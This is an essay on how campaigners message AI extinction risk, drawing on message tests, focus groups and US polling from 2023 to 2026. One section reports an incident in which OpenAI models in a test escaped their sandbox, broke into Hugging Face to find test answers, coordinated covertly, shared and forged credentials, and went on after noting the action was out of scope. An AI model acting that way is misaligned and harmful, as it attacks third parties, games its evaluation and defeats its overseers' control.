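Simple counting gives the idea behind the scores. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, including repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. Suppose people chose a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times. Its score is

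(1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500 ≈ +0.17.

If those two figures were reversed for a message about extinction, it would score −0.17, but people would still have chosen it over three other messages 600 times. A campaign that wants a few thousand committed volunteers might care more about those 600 choices than about the score.

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the 18 scores have to average about zero. Some message must come last, even if they are all good. The table shows three imaginary sets of messages and how much each message changes support for a law on AI. In each set, everyone ranks the messages in the same order.

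| Message | All persuade | None has any effect | All backfire | Score in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 points | 0 | −1 point | +1 |
| Children | +8 points | 0 | −2 points | 0 |
| Weapons | +7 points | 0 | −3 points | 0 |
| Extinction | +6 points | 0 | −4 points | −1 |

From the scores alone, a campaigner could not tell whether the extinction message had won over six people in a hundred or driven away four. Nor are the scores evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that a movement built around catastrophic risk could even be counterproductive. In Johanna's randomised experiment, her frightening article raised both concern and support for a pause, which suggests the opposite.

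The ranking also depends on people knowing what would move them, and the AI Impacts text about music gives some reason to doubt that they do. Participants in the October test did not have a real petition to sign.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. The other two averaged zero, which would have put mental health in the middle of the themes. A better or worse message about extinction could also have changed that theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages, though they think the theme matters more than the style.

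To measure persuasion, a pollster could show each person either one message or an unrelated text, then ask them to sign a petition. If 10% signed after reading the unrelated text and 13% after reading a message, the pollster would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing six themes against a control group would take over 12,000 people, about twelve times as many as the October test. A ranking is a reasonable way to cut 18 messages to a few before paying for the larger study, as long as the campaigner keeps one or two low-ranked messages in case the ranking is wrong.

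### The July focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The firm's president, Rich Thau, specialises in testing messages about public policy for trade associations and advocacy groups, according to NAR NXT's *Rich Thau*.

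The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026. The script began with problems people already worried about, moved on to future catastrophes, and then asked for regulation. It proposed six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The government would tighten export controls on AI chips.
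- States could pass their own AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

People supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, which makes this support less surprising.

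The part about catastrophe did not work as well. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. ControlAI also cites company heads, but alongside scientists who have no product to sell. The July result may therefore reflect people's views of these three men more than their views of experts in general.

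### An AI that broke out to cheat on a test

A real example appeared the same month. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had cut them off from the internet and relaxed the usual safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found a flaw in a service for installing software and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to look, though no person had directed them to do any of this.

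Many copies of the models were working on separate tasks. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages, shared login details and divided up the work. One noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face might be outside what it was supposed to do, and then pointed to its goal. Most of the copies already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

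Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company said an autonomous AI system had reached some internal data and login details, but it didn't yet know whose system it was. It found no sign of tampering with the models the public uses. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, and it has since called the incident a "warning shot".

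Experts disagree about what the incident means. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see it as the first real case of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had feared. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the test environment had never been properly sealed, because the models could connect to the service for installing software. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* blames the incident on a chain of poor human decisions and objects to talk of a rogue AI. People did make poor decisions, but the argument about losing control doesn't assume that engineers will be careful.

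The incident is good evidence for that argument's claim that an AI can pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended and get around their barriers. But it does little to show that people can't switch such a system off, since OpenAI took the main model out of use afterwards. The models were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to take over.

### The August focus groups

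Engagious held its second round on 13 and 20 August. It removed Musk, Altman and Amodei from the script and added a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says that what people had taken for conjecture in July now seemed real. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

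This result is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Suppose each of the four groups had eight people, so that 16 conservatives took part in each round. If 6 found the danger plausible in July and 11 did in August, that would look like a big improvement, but a gap at least that large would turn up about 16% of the time even if the two scripts were equally convincing.

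Parts of the script other than the story also changed. In August, the script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so themselves. Engagious thinks that acknowledgement may explain why participants mentioned so many films. The script also no longer claimed that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. It claimed instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, particularly among liberals. Listeners who agree with one part of a script may be readier to believe the next part.

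About two weeks of news also separated the rounds, though this probably mattered less, given how few participants had heard of the break-in.

The report doesn't name a client, and whoever paid for the research may have wanted a script that would win support for regulation. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But an AI company with a large advertising budget could probably produce something more convincing. In a real campaign, voters would also hear the company's version of the break-in.

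### Start with jobs, or say extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with harms people can already picture. Lawmakers are more likely to stand up to the AI industry over something voters care about, and voters rank AI low among their concerns. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to laws that make companies test their models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Those laws could later cover more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

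The July focus groups offer some support for this plan, since people wanted safety tests and a kill switch without first having to be convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. The November 2026 elections also showed that a local grievance can sway many voters. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy.

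But a campaign that starts with present harms may never get past them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers might settle for age limits on chatbots. Allies may also have different goals. Gage describes a faction of "AI populists" who see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as "organizing gateways" to demands about wealth and power. People who join over these issues may have no interest in superintelligence.

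Nate Soares makes the opposite case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote shortly before his book came out in 2025. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they will treat a fear of extinction as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The most serious worry they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger one, that superintelligence might start to wipe people out in as little as three years.

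Soares also thinks that a mild proposal makes an extreme danger harder to believe. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports. He had advised its authors to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one author concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

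One critic of the essay could not see who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. They disagree partly about whether a campaign should try to win the next vote or change what people think the vote is about.

His main evidence is the response to his book, which has a blunt title and an equally blunt message. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book about human extinction. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Nobody sent a milder book to similar people for comparison.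 The praise shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but it is weak evidence of how voters would respond to one.

### The organiser who changed approach

A PauseAI organiser began with roughly the same plan as Trippenbach and colleagues. The organiser expected people who joined over jobs or copyright to become concerned about extinction risk later, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. Recruiting people this way proved harder than expected. PauseAI persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group with 80,000 members opposed to AI-generated art to share its material, but got no response. A few media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.

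After about a year of thought, the organiser decided that extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does. The group can still campaign on current events. For example, when it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, protesters used their signs and speeches to present the risk of extinction as a major reason to care about those commitments.

The failure with the artists may have had other causes. Most of the 80,000 probably never saw the post. Artists who think of AI as theft may also dislike being told how powerful it is, as a reader of Kross's essay had noticed. And PauseAI was asking them to join an organisation, which is much harder than getting them to agree with a message. Still, the organiser had tried to turn one worry into another, and the plan to start with present harms depends on doing that. The October test measured only which message people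 found most compelling, not whether one worry could lead to another.

Critics have said that talking plainly about extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of this, which weakens the objection, but they don't show that such talk wins support for a law.

The better approach may depend on what the campaign wants. Someone worried only about jobs might well support safety tests for new models. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require people to give up much more, including medicines and growth that its supporters expect from AI, and voters would need to know why they should accept that. The August script combined the approaches, starting with present harms and working up to catastrophe. But Engagious did not test a script that began with extinction, so nobody knows whether the order helped.

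A direct comparison would randomly assign people to four groups. Three would get a script about jobs, about extinction, or moving from jobs to extinction, and the fourth would get something unrelated. Everyone would then say how much they support safety tests and how much they support a ban. If the jobs script raised support for tests but not for a ban, each side would have been right about its own goal.

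### Honesty

A campaigner whose greatest fear is extinction can honestly campaign about jobs, as long as the worry about jobs is sincere. The campaign becomes misleading when supporters would be surprised to learn what their signatures were for. Misleading them is also risky, because an opponent who finds the campaigner's other writing can publicize it. PauseAI avoided this problem in its protest by making a true complaint and openly saying why it cared.

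People can speak plainly about AI risk without sounding more certain than they are. One reader of Soares's essay rejects the claim that everyone would die but agreed with him about the value of confidence. Someone with that view can say, without apology, that the danger is real and that society should do more about it. Soares's own example of a confident reply is weaker. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates, lab heads and the most cited researchers don't, but the listener can fairly answer that other leading researchers are dismissive too.

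Campaigners also need to describe the break-in carefully. Engagious says the model was "engaging in deception", whereas OpenAI identifies four problems, namely cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the spread of goals from one copy to another. The copies did forge login credentials, so "deception" is defensible, but a campaigner doesn't need the word. Listeners should also hear that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards, that the damage was limited and that people stopped it. The reported account also changed. In July, Booth reported that the stolen information had helped the models score higher, but OpenAI's investigation later found that the break-in had not improved their scores. OpenAI published those findings on 26 August, six days after the last focus group, so some of what participants heard may already have been out of date.

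### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but it got no further than the driveway gate. According to the essay *On AI Doom*, the suspect was carrying documents expressing a belief that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. The essay is from a personal newsletter, and a court may reach a different conclusion about the motive.

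A single attack doesn't show that warnings about AI cause violence, since a great many people have heard the warnings and harmed nobody, but message tests can't show that the warnings are safe either. If researchers followed all 1,063 people from the October test and none became violent, they could rule out only rates of violence above about 0.28%, by the usual 95% standard. A rate of 0.28% among 260 million American adults would mean more than 700,000 violent people. Even a rate of one in ten million would mean 26 attackers, and no affordable survey could detect it.

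If campaigners responded by saying less about extinction, that would probably do little to protect anyone, because AI companies also make frightening forecasts. Altman, for example, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Anger about lost jobs or a local data centre can also turn violent.

Campaigners have more control over how they talk about their opponents. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant wanted people to call AI company staff evil, arguing that moral stigma had helped end slavery and limit landmine use. Others replied that most of these staff are not wicked, even if their work is terribly dangerous, and that such language makes it harder to think clearly. It could also encourage violence by someone who is already desperate. It seems wiser to condemn violence openly and give frightened people something lawful to do, such as supporting a particular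 bill. Johanna's experiment suggests that this needn't weaken the message, since readers of her hopeful article were more convinced that regulation would work.

### What small groups can teach a campaign

The focus groups show how starting small helps a campaigner learn. A national poll would have averaged liberals and conservatives, and the campaigner might have concluded that the message was mediocre and needed better music. Two days of focus groups showed who remained unconvinced, and that these people thought the danger was speculation.

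The groups were less help in finding a solution. Engagious had not foreseen that it would need a real example, and calls the timing of the break-in by OpenAI's models serendipitous. Without it, the firm might have gone into August with only a better-worded version of the same conjecture. This fits the objection that events can move people when arguments have failed, although this event had not moved most of the participants until somebody told them about it.

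Focus groups also differ from the conversations that Samin and other advocates have in mind. Participants hear a script, much as they would on television, and the firm doesn't adapt it to each person's doubts. So a campaigner could accept everything these tests show about small groups and still see no need to learn to persuade people one at a time.

A small experiment could show which of the August changes mattered. A researcher could randomly assign conservatives to one of four scripts, with or without the break-in story and with or without the admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. If the story raised the share who found catastrophe plausible from 40% to 55%, a total of about 340 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the same sample would provide an equally good test of the admission. The researcher would also need to ask who had already heard of the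 break-in, because it was new to most of the August participants and may not horrify people who already know about it.

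## Public opinion in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Focus groups can show why a few conservatives change their minds, but measuring change across the country requires a national poll that repeats the same question. Pollsters have repeated few questions about catastrophic AI risk over a long period. The most useful is YouGov's, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

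In April 2023, YouGov (2023) put this question to 20,810 adults, and 46% said they were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When YouGov asked again that November, the total was 43%. The CAIS statement had come out between the two polls, but they show no rise in concern. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a total of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording.

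By September 2026, liberals had become more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If each poll included about 500 liberals, chance could explain a change of about 6 points, but not the 19-point increase among liberals.

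The figures for conservatives are harder to interpret, because their worry could have changed between the two similar readings, which are three years apart. If it also dipped in 2024, it has since risen back to about its earlier level.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. He had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives who speak carefully to the press express the same fear in private.

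Two people who still worked at Anthropic quickly agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

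These opinions were not new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome from losing control of AI. Other researchers had resigned with warnings too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others hadn't.

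One possible reason is that it cost Coxon money. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful, although he still held shares in OpenAI. The timing may also have helped, because OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings a few days earlier and its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. With so much happening at once, nobody can say which of these mattered most.

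The subject quickly became political. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. But President Trump had told reporters on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about not winning in AI, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, an essay on the blog SmarterArticles (2026).

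### What the autumn polls found

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw very little risk or none. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

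CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This fits the October 2025 message test, in which warnings about weapons did better than warnings about extinction.

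In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll on 7 October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

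### How the question changes the answer

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned do not necessarily expect extinction, since people can be concerned about something unlikely. Questions about likelihood usually get lower figures. In an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News, reported by SmarterArticles, 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Questions about personal worry get even lower figures. In the 2023 polling that Wilson discussed, fewer than 10% of Americans worried about AI a lot.

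| What the question measures | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any concern about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely | Yahoo News, October 2025 | 53% |
| Strong concern about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% |
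| Extinction likely | The Argument, May and June 2026 | 27% |
| Destruction of humanity almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 17% |
| A lot of personal worry about AI | 2023 polling | Under 10% |

The 63% in the Politico poll isn't comparable with the 53% from 2025, because somebody who sees a moderate risk may not think the outcome likely. SmarterArticles nevertheless treats the 63% as a sign that belief rose after the September warnings. Comparing the 53% with the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain would suggest that belief had fallen, but that comparison is also unsound.

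Some people seem to use "somewhat likely" for anything they can't rule out. In 2023, when YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans called AI at least a somewhat likely cause, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion and 62% of an act of God.

Naming AI may also raise the concern people report. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The 2023 polls about AI found slightly more concern, even though anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology". This may be because people find a named danger easier to imagine.

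Support for a pause depends just as heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, against 31% who wanted it to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development apparently prefer a slowdown when it is an option.

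### The gap between the parties

AI was not a partisan subject until recently. In an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a research group that makes decision-making tools, people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. The table shows some later polls beside the 2023 figures. Some pollsters asked about party, others about ideology or 2024 vote.

| Date | View | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
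|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending humanity | 46% | 37% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | AI development is too fast | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% |
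| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

The questions about speed are the easiest to compare. YouGov found a 9-point gap between the parties in early May (YouGov, 2026) and a 5-point gap about three weeks later. In the AP-NORC poll after the warnings, the gap was about 25 points. Democrats answered roughly as they had in May, so most of the change was among Republicans, who had become less likely to say AI was moving too fast. Part of the difference may come from the pollsters' methods, since YouGov draws on people who volunteer for online surveys and NORC recruits its panel at random.

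The obvious explanation is Trump, who opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely than Democrats to give high priority to competing with countries like China. The best-known supporter of a ban was a left-wing senator, which may have contributed too.

But Republicans had not simply adopted the president's position. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, and nearly three quarters put safety ahead of innovation. The partisan gap is widest on how serious the problem is and whether AI is moving too fast, where Trump had taken a side, and much narrower on what people want from AI. Even in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which found the widest gap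 on seriousness, 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

### Belief, priority and behaviour

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought it likely to cause extinction. Even if all of that 6% thought extinction likely, more than three quarters of the voters who thought so ranked two other issues higher. The poll came before the September warnings, which may have raised AI's ranking.

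SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence for the same point. It cites a March 2026 Gallup poll that asked Americans how much they worried about 16 national problems. Healthcare ranked first, and AI did not appear because Gallup had not included it in the list.

People have also used AI more even as they have come to dislike it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In February 2026, YouGov found that 63% had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it.

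People can worry about AI and still use chatbots without being hypocrites, because the danger Coxon described comes from companies building more capable systems, and one person giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent that. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the AP, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He added that he could do nothing to control AI. Someone who believes that has little reason to write to a senator, however large they think the risk is.

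Elections give voters few chances to act on the worry either. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have to choose on other issues. Local ballot measures on data centres gave people a direct choice, and nearly all of those in November 2026 went against the industry. These results show that AI can decide a vote, but not that fear of extinction did, since people may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise.

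Voters can also suddenly start to care about an issue they had ranked low. The Argument's director of political data compared AI with abortion. Americans had long opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so. A colleague worried that AI would come to matter to voters because of a crisis.

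### What fits the dates

Much of the shift against AI came before the September warnings. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In February 2026, 63% of Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC found 64% in late September.

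Campaigners can't have caused a change of that size by talking to people directly. Eight points on Gallup's question is about 21 million adults. To persuade that many in a year, more than 8,000 advocates would each have had to hold 2,500 conversations and convince everyone they met. Their arguments could still have spread through journalists, films and friends. But concern fell slightly after the CAIS statement, the largest effort of this kind with polls before and after it.

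Worries about jobs and power bills fit the timing of the public's souring on AI better than fear of extinction does. In March, 70% of Americans told a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that young adults were increasingly wary of AI and feared losing work to it. Axios also mentions power bills and data centres, and says that people were souring on AI long before extinction became a mainstream subject. The concern about extinction that YouGov and MarketingProfs reported fell after 2023, as the general mood improved, so some people may answer the extinction question according to how they feel about AI in general.

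People who use AI are not consistently more or less worried about it than people who don't. In 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. In March 2026, YouGov found that most people who had not used AI expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. The two polls asked different questions. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so neither poll shows that using AI changed anyone's mind.

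The Hugging Face break-in happened too late to explain why opinion soured in the spring, and by mid-August most people in the Engagious focus groups still hadn't heard of it. It probably influenced the public more through the insiders than directly, since Marks cited such break-ins in his post and the press repeated what he said.

Few of the September polls repeated a question that the same pollster had asked recently, so it is still unknown whether the insiders' warnings changed public opinion. YouGov repeated its question about AI ending humanity, but compared the answers with those from 2023, so the rise among liberals could have happened at any time in between. Quinnipiac had a more recent comparison. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, little changed since March. That is weak evidence against a large general effect, but people can become more afraid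 of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. A pollster who had asked 1,600 people YouGov's extinction question the week before Coxon resigned, and another 1,600 the week after, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise.

Party politics explains the split better than it explains the overall level of concern. If the warnings and the break-in had persuaded everyone who heard of them, conservatives should have become more concerned too. Perhaps fewer conservatives heard of them, or perhaps they distrusted the messengers, as conservatives in the July focus groups seemed to when the script quoted the heads of AI companies.

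Britain could help to separate these explanations, because people there read the same warnings but have no president telling them not to worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found concern growing there in September too, which suggests that worry can rise without American party politics. If party cues caused the American split, left and right should differ less in Britain. The gap between worry and behaviour is similar in both countries. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026 that PauseAI, which helped to organise it, called the largest ever held about AI safety.

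### How the insiders came to be worried

A fast national shift caused by events would count against the sequencing argument, because the public would have changed its mind before advocates learned to persuade individuals. The polls show that Americans broadly became more negative about AI, though arguments about extinction had little to do with it. They also show that fear of extinction rose among liberals, but nobody can say exactly when. Neither change clearly shows that events persuaded the whole country that AI could end humanity.

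Supporters of the argument could also reply that somebody had earlier persuaded the insiders themselves. Hubinger's history gives this some support. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), he recalls reading "the Sequences", a long series of online essays by Yudkowsky, around the time he started college. He later ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College and met people from MIRI at a conference. They invited him to a programming internship. While there, he joined a summer programme where people were discussing AI safety, and he became interested in how a trained system could end up with a different aim from the one its makers intended. His work on this led to an internship at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher.

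Personal contact mattered at nearly every stage, but the essays came first, and anyone could read them online. Hubinger was also already looking for the most useful thing to do with his career. He describes people inviting him to places but doesn't mention anyone arguing him out of a doubt.

Coxon gives events a larger role. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because AI was speeding up and was not under control. AI's progress in mathematics had shown him that it was speeding up, and the Hugging Face break-in had made an escape from human control seem plausible. But he drew these conclusions among people who already took the danger seriously. He said that staff at Anthropic debated the risks openly, and that when he discussed leaving with many colleagues, he found broad agreement that the industry's course was dangerous. A researcher surrounded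 by sceptics might have stayed despite the same news.

Coxon's account also resembles Granovetter's model of a crowd, in which people act once enough others have. He said his colleagues kept working because they had accepted that the race would happen anyway. Hubinger and Marks spoke out after he did. But he was not the first to speak out, since more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

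We can't tell from three people who chose to speak how the rest of the industry came to its views, or from two interviews what either man would have believed without the people around him. AI safety groups may have persuaded many of Anthropic's staff, or the company may have attracted people who were already worried. These insiders also weren't a lay audience. Hubinger had been programming since middle school, and Coxon had studied mathematics at Cambridge. Even a complete record of who persuaded them would support only the transmission version of the argument, in which convinced people pass a belief on. It would not be evidence that anyone had learned to convince lay people, such as a truck driver in Minnesota.
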